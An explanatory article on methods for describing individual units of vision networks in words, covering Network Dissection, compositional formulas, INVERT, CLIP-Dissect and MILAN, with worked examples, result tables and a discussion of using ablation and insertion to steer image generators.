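# Describing the neurons of vision networks in words, and using the descriptions to steer image generators

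## What is a unit in a vision network, and why describe it in words?

Image classifiers and image generators are neural networks: long chains of simple arithmetic, arranged in layers, whose numerical settings (the weights) come from training on large collections of pictures. Each layer contains many small parts that output numbers. Researchers call these parts units or neurons. Nobody decides in advance what a unit should respond to, yet trained networks contain many units whose behaviour a person can name. One responds to birds and poles, another to horizontal lines along the bottom edge of objects. Starting with Network Dissection, a method published in 2017, researchers have built programs that do this naming automatically. The work belongs to interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Much of it concerns whether a description is true of its unit, and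 whether switching the unit on or off has the effect that people would expect from the description.

A unit is usually defined broadly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines it as any part of a network that could have a meaning of its own and that outputs a single number for a given input. This includes single neurons and weighted combinations of neurons. In most vision work, though, a unit is one channel of a convolutional layer.

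### One photograph through a classifier

VGG-16 is an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers and three more layers after them. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studies a copy trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as ski resort, bedroom and airfield. The network takes each photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels.

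A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the grid that it receives. At each position a filter multiplies the numbers in a little window (3 by 3 positions in VGG-16) by its own weights, adds up the products and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. For one filter at position p,

a(p) = max(0, b + Σ w(c, d) · s(c, p + d))

Here s(c, p + d) is the value of channel c of the previous layer at a position d steps away from p. The sum runs over every channel of that layer and the whole window, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The filter uses the same weights at every position, so a pattern that activates it in the left half of a picture also activates it in the right half. Its outputs over all positions form a grid called a feature map. A filter and its feature map make up one channel, which is the unit. The number at each position in the map is the unit's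 activation there.

The network shrinks the grid between groups of layers. By the last convolutional layer, the grid is only 14 by 14, and neighbouring positions correspond to points 16 pixels apart in the photograph. This layer has 512 channels, so it represents the photograph as 512 feature maps of 196 numbers each. The three remaining layers convert these roughly 100,000 numbers into 365 scores, one for each kind of scene.

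If the photograph shows an airliner on a runway, the feature map of unit 150 in that last convolutional layer will typically have high activations over the airliner and low ones almost everywhere else. The training labels included airfield, hangar and runway but not airplane, and pictures of those scenes do not always contain one. Bau and colleagues tested the unit on ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs sorted by object, using its highest activation in each picture as its score. Counting a picture as an airplane whenever the score passed 23.4 gave a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%. That is high for one channel out of 512 that was not trained to detect airplanes, but well short of what a dependable detector would need.

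### From activations to a set of pictures

To describe a unit, researchers first need to know what activates it. The standard procedure is to show the network a large set of images (the probing dataset), record the unit's activations, and keep the images that produce the highest ones. Researchers then enlarge the unit's feature map to the size of each image and mark the region where the activation passes a threshold. These marked images are the unit's exemplar set. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, define the set as every input x with f(x) > η, where f(x) is the unit's activation and η is the threshold. In practice they keep 15 images per unit and set η at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations.

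The MILAN paper opens with the example of a unit in a scene classifier that becomes active on patches of grass near animals and stays inactive on grass with no animals nearby. MILAN, the program it introduces, writes phrases such as "grass near animals" from exemplar sets. A weakness of these sets is that they hold only pictures that activate the unit. If most of the grass in the probing dataset has animals on it, fifteen pictures of grass with a cow or a sheep in view could come from a unit that detects grass near animals or from one that detects any grass. Telling the two apart requires pictures that leave the unit inactive.

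Hernandez and colleagues warn that descriptions made this way are partial and may be noisy. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) adds evidence for this warning. It reports that the highest range of a neuron's activations accounts for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that the inputs behind its weaker activations often look very different. Because an exemplar set contains only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, a phrase can fit every picture in the set and still miss most of what the unit does.

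### Generators run in the other direction

A generator turns numbers into a picture. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a second network tries to tell the generator's pictures from real photographs, and the generator learns to make that harder. Bau and colleagues examined a GAN generator that makes pictures of kitchens. Its input is a list of 512 random numbers, called the latent code and usually written z. Fifteen convolutional layers turn the code into a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. The feature maps grow from 4 by 4 in the earliest layers to 16 by 16 in the fifth, and eventually to full size.

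The notation that later work relies on comes from Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, an earlier study by much the same group. They cut the generator in two at a chosen layer. The first part, h, computes that layer's feature maps r from the latent code, and the second part, f, computes the picture x from the feature maps:

r = h(z), x = f(r)

r contains everything needed to make the picture, so a researcher can stop the computation after h, overwrite some of the numbers in r, and then run f on the result.

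This reverses the relation between a unit and the object it corresponds to. Unit 381 in the kitchen generator is active where lampshades appear, but it cannot be detecting them, because it activates before the picture exists. Instead, it takes part in the computation that produces the picture. Exemplar sets still work for a generator, but the network generates the pictures in them, and the marked regions show what appeared where the unit was active.

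That is only a correlation. Bau and colleagues point out in *GAN Dissection* that a unit which closely tracks an object might not be what causes the object, and that objects tend to depend on more than one unit. To find out, they intervene. They pick a set of units U and a set of positions P, and split r into the activations of U at P and all the rest:

- Ablation sets the chosen activations to zero and leaves the rest alone, which gives the picture f(0, rest).
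- Insertion forces them to a high constant k, which gives the picture f(k, rest). The value of k depends on the kind of object.

The latent code stays the same, so any difference between the pictures comes from the intervention. If trees vanish under ablation and appear under insertion, the units in U cause the generator to draw trees. Ablation also works in classifiers. The researcher sets a unit's output to zero without retraining the network, then measures which classes the network now gets wrong.

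### Joint embeddings and sparse autoencoders

Newer work relies on two further tools. One is the joint image-text embedding, and the best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers (a vector) and one that turns text into a vector of the same length. Training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). After training, the angle between a picture's vector and a phrase's vector measures how well the two match. Researchers can apply this measure to exemplar sets to search for units by text. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) average the vectors of the 64 image patches that most excite a unit, giving more weight to stronger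 activations, and compare the average with the vector of a query such as "red dress". They use SigLIP 2, a more recent model of the same type as CLIP.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) addresses a different difficulty. Many units respond to several unrelated things, and a leading explanation, known as superposition, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, as *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) recounts. An SAE is a small extra network that re-expresses a layer's activations in terms of a larger number of features. Let x now stand for the activations of all channels at one position. The SAE computes a much longer list z (no relation to the latent code), in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds x from it:

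z = φ(E(x − b) + c), x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned constants, and φ is a rule that sets most entries to zero. Training rewards a close match between x̂ and x. One common version adds a penalty that pushes the SAE to use as few features as possible, as *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains. Another keeps only the few largest entries. Column i of D is the decoder direction of feature i, the pattern that this feature adds to the layer when it is active. To switch the feature on, a researcher adds a multiple of that pattern to the layer's activations, which is insertion along a learned direction. Each entry of z is a single number that depends on the input, so an SAE feature counts as a unit under the definition of Oikarinen and colleagues and can be described like any other unit.

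### Three claims in one description

A reader can interpret a unit's description, such as "grass near animals", in three ways, and evidence for one interpretation is not evidence for the others.

They can take it as a claim about what activates the unit. For example, the activation rises when the network is shown a cow in a meadow, but not when it is shown an empty lawn. Oikarinen and colleagues call this kind of description input-based. It should separate the inputs that cause high activation from those that do not, and new pictures of both sorts are enough to test it. Most published descriptions are input-based.

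Readers can also take the description as a claim about what the network uses the unit for. The exemplar set cannot confirm, for example, that the scene classifier relies on this unit to tell pastures from parks. The layers above might give the unit's output almost no weight, or might use it for something the pictures do not suggest. The obvious test is ablation, which sets the unit's output to zero. If the classifier does rely on the unit to tell pastures from parks, its accuracy on pastures should then fall.

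Or they can take it as a claim about what will appear when someone switches the unit on. This reading only makes sense in a generator. If a generator had a unit with the same exemplar set, forcing that unit on over a patch of bare earth might produce grass, grass with a sheep on it, or little change if other units do most of the drawing of animals. The phrase is compatible with all of these results, and only insertion can show which one occurs.

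Oikarinen and colleagues group the last two readings, use and insertion, as output-based, since both concern how changing the unit's activation alters the network's output. In their view, an ideal explanation would cover both the input and output sides, possibly in different words for each. Use and insertion are still worth separating because their results can differ. If several groups of units can each draw a tree, ablating one group changes little, but forcing that group on might well add a tree. A unit can also be necessary for an object without being sufficient for it. In *ESSI*, a study of SAE features in a diffusion model (a generator that makes pictures by removing noise), Baker (2026) scores the same features separately on removal and insertion. Baker notes that of three earlier methods, one came with scores for removal only, one for insertion only and one for neither.

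A description can hold for what excites a unit but fail for what the unit produces. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) gives a good example from an SAE feature in a diffusion model, though it is only one feature, judged by eye. Images optimised to excite the feature show clear diagonal strokes, but adding it during generation produced pictures with no consistent diagonal structure. Descriptions can also fail on both counts. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested machine-written descriptions of neurons in a language model, first against relevant inputs and then by intervention. The descriptions predicted activations poorly, and the interventions gave little or no evidence of causal effects.

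### What people want descriptions for

The simplest use of these descriptions is to catalogue a network's units. A large classifier can have thousands of channels, far more than anyone will inspect by hand, and a list of phrases is easy to search. Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, store one vector for every neuron, so users can search for a concept by typing it or compare what two models have learned. The project page of Hernandez and colleagues notes that free phrases can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to include in a fixed list of labels.

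Descriptions can also be used to audit a network, to check whether it contains something it should not. Hernandez and colleagues examined classifiers trained on a version of ImageNet with all faces blurred for privacy. They searched the descriptions for words such as "face", "nose" and "eyes", then inspected the matching units by hand. They found 142 face-selective units, a few of which seemed to respond mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces. Comparable networks trained on the unblurred pictures had 213. An audit like this only needs the descriptions to be right about what excites a unit, and the inspection by hand guards against the ones that are wrong.

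Repairing or controlling a network requires more from a description. An engineer who deletes units described as responding to written text, hoping to stop words in a picture from misleading a classifier, relies on an assumption about what the network uses those units for. In the painting program that Bau and colleagues built, a brush stroke for "dome" forces 20 units on, and the artist depends entirely on what then appears in the image. A company that wants an image generator to stop producing a particular kind of content also depends on how units affect the output. It starts with the name of the content and has to find matching units, a task Baker considers more important than naming units one at a time. A description that is accurate about exemplars may still not help with this task. Xu and colleagues start from the observation that interpreting a feature does not establish whether anyone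 can use it to control what the model generates.

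## How is a unit matched to a word from a fixed list?

The earliest automatic method picks a unit's label from a list of concepts that people drew up beforehand. It compares where the unit is active with where people have marked each concept, and chooses the concept that fits best. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) developed this method for image classifiers in *Network Dissection*. Most later methods follow the same general procedure but change either the list or the way of scoring a match.

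### Network Dissection, step by step

The list comes from Broden, a collection of pictures that Bau and colleagues assembled from five older collections. It covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. People outlined most of these concepts pixel by pixel. Scene and texture labels cover a whole picture, and a program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Each colour appears in an average of 59,250 pictures, but each scene in only 38.

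To label a unit, the program

1. runs every Broden picture through the classifier and records the unit's feature map;
2. finds the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every picture;
3. enlarges each feature map to the size of the annotations, filling in values between the grid points, and marks the pixels that reach the threshold (the unit's mask);
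4. compares the mask with the marked regions of each concept and computes their intersection over union (IoU);
5. gives the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and counts it as a detector of that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

For unit k and concept c,

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

Here M(x) is the unit's mask on picture x, L(x) is the region of x labeled c, and the bars denote the number of pixels. The sums run over all pictures in the collection that have labels for c's category. For example, if c is a texture, the sums leave out pictures with no texture labels.

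Suppose a unit is active on 120 pixels and "water" covers 200, with 80 pixels in common. Together they cover 120 + 200 − 80 = 240 pixels, so the IoU is 80/240 = 0.33. Real units rarely score that high. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) single out some bus and airplane units as especially good, with IoUs above 0.25. The cut-off is far lower, and 13 shared pixels would be enough to pass it in the example above.

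*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained. It is probably low partly because the masks are small. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and the mask covers 0.5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1 even when every active pixel lies inside the concept, and a mask scattered at random would score under 0.005. A score of 0.04 is therefore hard to reach by chance, but in this example it would also mean that more than half of the active pixels lie outside the concept, which is a large share for a unit called a detector. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks much the same, which supports comparisons between networks more than it supports any single label.

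### How many units get a label, and how good are the labels?

The share of units that pass the 0.04 cut-off depends heavily on the layer and the network. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, ran Network Dissection on a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes, using part of Broden. Each unit's best IoU averaged 0.058 in the last group of convolutional layers and 0.012 in the group before it, where the scores varied so little that hardly any unit can have reached 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* reports that "only a small fraction" of units in the original study's ResNet passed the cut-off, and that only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit.

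Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels for units in AlexNet, an older classifier with five convolutional layers, trained on scenes. Paid raters saw 15 pictures per unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and voted on whether a phrase described most of the highlighted regions. The percentages below cover only the units for which raters had accepted a phrase written by another person.

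| AlexNet layer | Units | Units people could name | Human phrase accepted on a second vote | Network Dissection label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 91% | 71% |

In the last layer, 71% of 194 units is about 138, a little over half the layer. In the first layer, it is about 21 of 96. Acceptance also varied with the kind of concept. Zhou and colleagues report that in the last layer, raters accepted 86% of the scene labels and 75% of the object labels but only 39% of the texture labels. They accepted 96% of the phrases that people had written for texture units, so they could recognise the textures, but Broden's 47 texture words often didn't describe them.

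Much of the original study uses the labels to compare networks, by counting the distinct concepts that have at least one detector in a layer. Most detectors in the early layers respond to colours and textures, while most in the last layer respond to objects and parts. Training on scenes produces more detectors than training on single objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs has almost no colour detectors. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units raised the number of distinct concepts with almost no change in accuracy, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more. Random mixtures of a layer's units match far fewer concepts than the units themselves, which suggests that it makes sense to label single units.

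### Combining words with AND, OR and NOT

A single word is often too coarse to describe a unit. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) keeps the masks and the IoU but lets the label be a formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

A formula can match a unit better than a single word does. The unit in the example above has an IoU of 0.33 for "water". Suppose "river" covers another 60 pixels and the unit is active on 30 of them. "Water OR river" then covers 260 pixels and shares 110 with the unit, so the IoU is 110/270 = 0.41. Suppose 90 of those 260 pixels are blue, and the unit is active on only 5 of the blue ones. "(Water OR river) AND NOT blue" then covers 170 pixels and shares 105 with the unit, which raises the IoU to 105/185 = 0.57.

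Over a thousand concepts can be combined into far too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas use beam search. The program scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with every concept on the list, keeps the ten best new formulas, and repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum length. On the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single words to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Some of that rise is automatic, because a search that allows longer formulas can still choose a shorter one.

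A formula can correct a label that was too narrow. Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula includes pitches, volleyball courts, baseball stadiums, tennis courts and similar places, excludes football fields, and has an IoU of 0.17. The unit apparently responds to sports fields in general. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% responded to at least some things unrelated to each other.

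Beam search can also miss the best formula, because at each step it keeps only the top ten and may drop one that would have become the best with another concept or two. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) gives an example of such a miss and presents a search method that is guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU.

### Ranking whole pictures with INVERT

Outlining concepts pixel by pixel takes a lot of work. Bykov and colleagues' method, INVERT, only requires knowing which pictures contain a concept. It reduces the unit's feature map to one number per picture, usually its average, and measures how well that number separates pictures with the concept from pictures without it.

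INVERT labels a unit with the concept, or the AND/OR/NOT formula, that has the highest AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If every picture that contains the concept is paired with every picture that does not, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the unit is more active on the picture with the concept. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is what guessing gives. For example, a unit might have activations of 9, 7 and 4 on three pictures of dogs and 8, 3, 2 and 1 on four pictures without dogs. The dog picture has the higher activation in 10 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC for "dog" is 0.83.

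This favours narrow concepts. Bykov and colleagues used 50,000 ImageNet pictures, with 1,000 classes of 50 pictures each and 473 broader categories, and single classes tended to score highest. INVERT therefore lets the researcher set a minimum share of pictures that a label must cover. For unit 88 of a ResNet-18, the formula "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" covers 0.3% of the pictures and has an AUC of 0.96. With a minimum of 1%, INVERT instead gives a formula for public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, with an AUC of 0.82. Both formulas are reasonable descriptions, and the researcher has to choose between them.

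The AUC can also be tested for significance with the Mann–Whitney test, which gives the probability of a gap this large if the concept made no difference to the activations. For one unit in a vision transformer (a classifier that processes a picture as a sequence of patches), a deliberately poor label failed the test with p = 0.35, and INVERT's own labels passed with p < 0.005. But INVERT picks the best of 1,473 concepts, and about 74 of them would pass at the usual 0.05 level by chance even if the unit's activations were random. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence for the winning label unless the p-value accounts for the search.

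A better check uses the units in the last layer of a classifier. Each stands for one class, so its correct label is the name of that class. On three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT found the right class for 73% to 87% of these units, and Network Dissection for about 19%. But this comparison puts Network Dissection at a disadvantage, because the units output a single number instead of a feature map, and Bykov and colleagues made the concept masks out of rectangular bounding boxes. The gap almost disappears on two networks that output a map for each class. On one, INVERT reached 98.8% and Network Dissection 95.1%, and on the other, both reached 95.2%.

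The choice of score can change the label a unit gets. In the last group of layers in the scene-trained ResNet-18, the labels with the highest AUC had an average IoU of only 0.006.

### Replacing the annotations with CLIP

INVERT still needs pictures that people have labelled. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids this by using CLIP, the joint image-text embedding, to measure how well each word fits each picture. Both the pictures and the words can therefore come from any source. The default word list is the 20,000 most common English words.

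CLIP-Dissect first builds a concept matrix P, with a row for each picture and a column for each word:

P(i, j) = I(i) · T(j)

I(i) is CLIP's vector for picture i, and T(j) is its vector for word j. Their inner products, I(i) · T(j), form a matrix in which each column shows how strongly one word fits each picture in the collection. The unit also has one value for each picture, its average activation. Its label is the word whose column best matches those values.

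A lot depends on how one measures the match. Cosine similarity, the obvious choice, works badly, probably because it gives too much weight to pictures that barely activate the unit. Oikarinen and Weng settled on a score they call SoftWPMI (a soft version of weighted pointwise mutual information):

score(t) = Σ log(1 + m(x) · (p(t|x) − 1)) − λ log p(t)

- p(t|x) is the probability that CLIP assigns to word t for picture x when it has to spread its probability over the whole list.
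- m(x) is the assumed probability that picture x is a true example of what the unit responds to. It falls from 0.998 for the most activating picture to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others, which drop out of the sum.
- p(t) is how well the word fits the units of the layer on average. Subtracting its logarithm penalises words that fit almost any unit. The weight λ is 1 in their experiments.

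If m(x) were exactly 1 for the top pictures, one picture that did not fit the word at all would rule the word out, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. With the values above, such a picture lowers the word's score by about 6.2 points at the top of the ranking and 3.5 at the hundredth place, so a word can still be chosen even if a few pictures do not fit it.

Oikarinen and Weng tested this on the final layer of ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, with the 1,000 class names as the list. SoftWPMI picked the exact class name for 95.0% of the units, compared with 87.0% for the version with a hard cut-off for the top pictures and 15.9% for cosine similarity. Accuracy fell to 46.2% when the pictures came from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures from other classes. The researchers also compared CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection on 267 output units of a scene classifier, giving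 both methods Broden's pictures and words. CLIP-Dissect was right for 58% of the units and Network Dissection for 44%, even though only Network Dissection used the human annotations. CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

Labels for output units can be checked against the class names assigned in training, but hidden units have no known correct labels. Two evaluators compared the labels of randomly chosen hidden units with each unit's ten most activating pictures, and judged about 65% of the labels a good match, ranging from 41% to 82% depending on the layer. In a larger crowdsourced study, the labels scored 3.57 out of 5 on average, against 2.61 for words picked at random, so the raters were fairly generous to wrong labels. Both studies showed only the most activating pictures. When Oikarinen and Weng included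 pictures that activated the units less strongly, the labels fitted the top 0.1% of pictures quite well, but many pictures from the top 1% and 5% were only loosely related.

CLIP-Dissect averages over the feature map, which discards the information about where in the picture the unit is active. FALCON (Kalibhat and colleagues, 2023) keeps some of that information by focusing on the active regions of the top pictures, and uses CLIP to match those regions against a large collection of captions. According to the overview in *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), SAND (Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) also localises the activity and matches it to captions with CLIP.

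### What a fixed list costs

A search for the best match returns a word even when nothing on the list fits. A unit whose concept is missing from the list therefore gets a wrong label, unless the method has a cut-off, in which case the unit probably gets no label and counts as uninterpretable. Bau and colleagues acknowledge this for Broden, so their counts of detectors depend partly on which concepts the list includes. Cut-offs are still common. Oikarinen and Weng's cut-off keeps about 70% of the units in one network and 78% in another. *From Colors to Classes* (2025), which applies CLIP-Dissect to vision transformers, also analyses only units that score above a threshold.

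Bykov and colleagues give an example of a misleading label. Using ImageNet's categories, INVERT labelled one unit of a ResNet-18 "African chameleon". When they added 50 pictures with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin-script ones, the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. This unit has one of the three largest weights for the class "carton", so the classifier appears to use Chinese watermarks as evidence for cardboard boxes, which nobody could have guessed from the original label. But the researchers knew to add watermarks only because earlier work had found that ImageNet classifiers depend on them.

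Formulas help somewhat when the list lacks the right word, since what several wrong words have in common can suggest it. Mu and Andreas found a unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, which Broden has no label for, so a person had to look at the pictures to see the connection. Of the 88 units in their sample that had learned something meaningful, 28 were like this, with a coherent visual pattern behind words that seemed unrelated.

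The other remedy is a longer list. Oikarinen and Weng compared CLIP-Dissect's labels for ResNet-50's output units with the true class names, scoring similarity with a language model's sentence embeddings, where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 words, 0.47 with 10,000 and 0.53 with 20,000. It was 0.97 when the list was the class names themselves. Adding a word to CLIP-Dissect only requires editing a text file, whereas Network Dissection would need new outlines.

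Some errors remain however long the list is. CLIP-Dissect gave the label "zebra" to a unit that seems to detect stripes, although "stripes" was on the list and the method gave that label to other units. It labelled a unit for blue as "underwater" and completely missed one that responds to white backgrounds. The method can only tell apart concepts that CLIP can tell apart in the pictures, and Oikarinen and Weng warn that it may not work for specialised material such as astronomical images.

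Zaigrajew and colleagues looked at how often a predefined list misses the concept a unit responds to. Their program starts with ImageNet's class names, has a language model propose alternatives, and tests each proposal on pictures from an image generator. On average, predefined vocabularies had missed about a quarter of the concepts it found. One unit's first label was "pool table", but pictures of weightlifting activated it more strongly.

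## How can a program write its own description of a unit?

A program can learn to describe units from descriptions that people have written. In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues published MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons), the first method to do this for single units in vision networks. They paid people to describe thousands of exemplar sets, trained a captioning network on the results, and used it to describe new units. The method uses mutual information as a correction that favours specific phrases over vague ones.

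### Favouring specific phrases

MILAN starts from a unit's exemplar set, E, with its 15 images and their marked regions. A good description is one that people would use for these regions. But people could call the contents of almost any exemplar set "objects", so a phrase can be a likely answer and still reveal very little about the unit. MILAN therefore gives each phrase d the score

score(d) = log p(d|E) − λ log p(d)

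Here p(d|E) is the probability that a person would describe the regions in E with the phrase d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any unit at all. With λ = 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information between the phrase and the exemplar set, which measures how much more likely the phrase becomes once the person has seen the pictures. Hernandez and colleagues found that λ = 1 tends to produce broken English because it penalises common words such as "the", so they set λ to 0.2.

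Suppose the exemplar set shows grass with animals on it, and MILAN compares three phrases. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Phrase | log p(d\|E) | log p(d) | Score with λ = 0.2 | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | −2.0 | −1.5 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| grass near animals | −2.6 | −6.0 | −1.4 | 3.4 |
| grass animals | −5.0 | −10.0 | −3.0 | 5.0 |

If MILAN used p(d|E) alone, it would choose "animals", which is almost twice as probable as "grass near animals". But people use "animals" for many units and "grass near animals" for very few, so with λ = 0.2 the longer phrase gets the highest score. With λ = 1, the ungrammatical "grass animals" would come first because hardly anyone writes it. CLIP-Dissect's SoftWPMI score subtracts a similar term to avoid favoring descriptions that apply to many units.

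### Two networks and a search

Hernandez and colleagues estimate p(d|E) with a captioner adapted from Show, Attend and Tell, a 2015 network that describes single pictures. Their version has to describe what 15 marked regions have in common. For each exemplar set, it

1. runs every image through a ResNet-101 classifier trained on ImageNet and takes the feature maps at five depths, to capture both fine texture and whole objects;
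2. shrinks the unit's mask to the size of each feature map, multiplies the two, and adds up the result over all positions, which leaves one number per channel;
3. joins these numbers into a single vector per image;
4. writes a phrase of up to 15 words, one word at a time, using a recurrent network that takes a new weighted average of the 15 image vectors before each word.

A second recurrent network estimates p(d). It learns only from the text of the human descriptions, so p(d) reflects how common a phrase is among descriptions of units, which may differ from how common it is in English.

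Hernandez and colleagues use beam search to find the best phrase, as Mu and Andreas did, but over words instead of logical formulas. At each step, the search keeps the 50 partial phrases that are most probable under the captioner. It then reranks the final 50 by the full score. This keeps out most of the broken English, but MILAN can only choose a specific phrase if the captioner already assigns it a fairly high probability.

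### MILANNOTATIONS

The captioner needs examples of people describing what several image regions have in common. Existing caption collections describe whole scenes in single pictures, so Hernandez and colleagues collected their own set, MILANNOTATIONS. It covers seven networks:

- AlexNet and ResNet-152 classifiers, each in one version trained on ImageNet and one trained on the scene collection Places365 (10,336 units in all)
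- two BigGAN generators, one for each of the same collections (8,736 units)
- DINO, a vision transformer that learned from ImageNet pictures without their labels (1,200 units)

That makes 20,272 units, although the project page gives the figure as 17,000. More than 40% of them belong to generators.

Three people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, described each unit. They looked at its 15 images and summarised everything inside the highlighted regions in one sentence. The researchers warned them that the regions might show several different things. Each description took about 30 seconds and paid $0.08. Workers needed at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 95%. They also had to pass a short test, in which they picked the best description for each of two units from a network outside the collection.

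Even careful workers who pass these checks can describe the same pictures differently. For one ResNet-152 unit, the three descriptions were "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three may be reasonable, but a captioner trained on them is given three different answers for the same input.

### Agreement with human descriptions

To test MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues left some of the annotated units out of its training and compared its phrases for those units with the human ones. They measured the similarity with BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), which was developed for machine translation and image captions. Older measures mostly count shared words, so for the reference sentence "people like foreign cars", they give a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars", which is much closer in meaning.

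BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word (or piece of a word) into a vector that depends on the words around it. It then computes

- recall R: for each word in the human text, the similarity to the closest word in the machine's text, averaged over the human text;
- precision P: the same in the other direction, averaged over the machine's text;
- the final score F = 2PR / (P + R).

For one unit, a person wrote "noses" and MILAN wrote "dog noses". Suppose the two occurrences of "noses" have a similarity of 0.9, and "dog" and "noses" have a similarity of 0.5. Then R is 0.9, P is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7, and F is 0.79.

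Even unrelated sentences tend to get high raw scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version, (F − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score of randomly paired sentences. A rescaled score of 0 means that two sentences are no more similar than the average random pair. The scores in the MILAN paper are probably rescaled, since some of them are close to zero.

In the main comparison, MILAN trained on six of the networks and described the units of the seventh:

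| Network left out | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Captioner alone | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | .01 | .24 | .34 | .38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | .02 | .21 | .31 | .37 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | .01 | .25 | .27 | .35 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | .03 | .22 | .30 | .31 |

MILAN scored highest on all four networks. The correction for common phrases added between .01 and .08 to the captioner's score.

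The gap between MILAN and the two older methods is harder to interpret. Mu and Andreas's Compositional Explanations outputs logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which isn't how people usually describe pictures. It also had a smaller vocabulary than Network Dissection in this test, and Network Dissection ran without its texture labels. MILAN was trained on descriptions from the same pool of workers who wrote the reference descriptions, so it learned their phrasing as well as their judgement of what the pictures show. The near-zero scores in the first column are therefore poor evidence that the formulas are wrong.

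### Transfer to other networks

MILAN is only useful if it can describe units in networks that nobody has annotated. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by training it on one kind of network and testing it on another:

| Trained on | Tested on | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-152 | .28 |
| ResNet-152 | AlexNet | .35 |
| Convolutional networks | Vision transformer | .34 |
| ImageNet networks | Places365 networks | .30 |
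| Places365 networks | ImageNet networks | .33 |
| Classifiers | BigGAN | .34 |
| BigGAN | Classifiers | .27 |

For comparison, MILAN was also trained on 90% of the units in a single network and tested on the other 10%. It scored .28 to .47 on the four classifiers, and .49 and .52 on the two BigGANs.

BigGAN units are therefore the easiest to describe when MILAN is trained on other units from the same generator, but much of that advantage disappears when it is trained only on classifier units. Transfer in the opposite direction, from BigGANs to classifiers, is worse still, at .27. The amount of training data probably doesn't explain this, because the BigGANs supplied only about 15% fewer units than the classifiers. Insertion experiments are needed to test whether the BigGAN descriptions are good enough for steering the generator.

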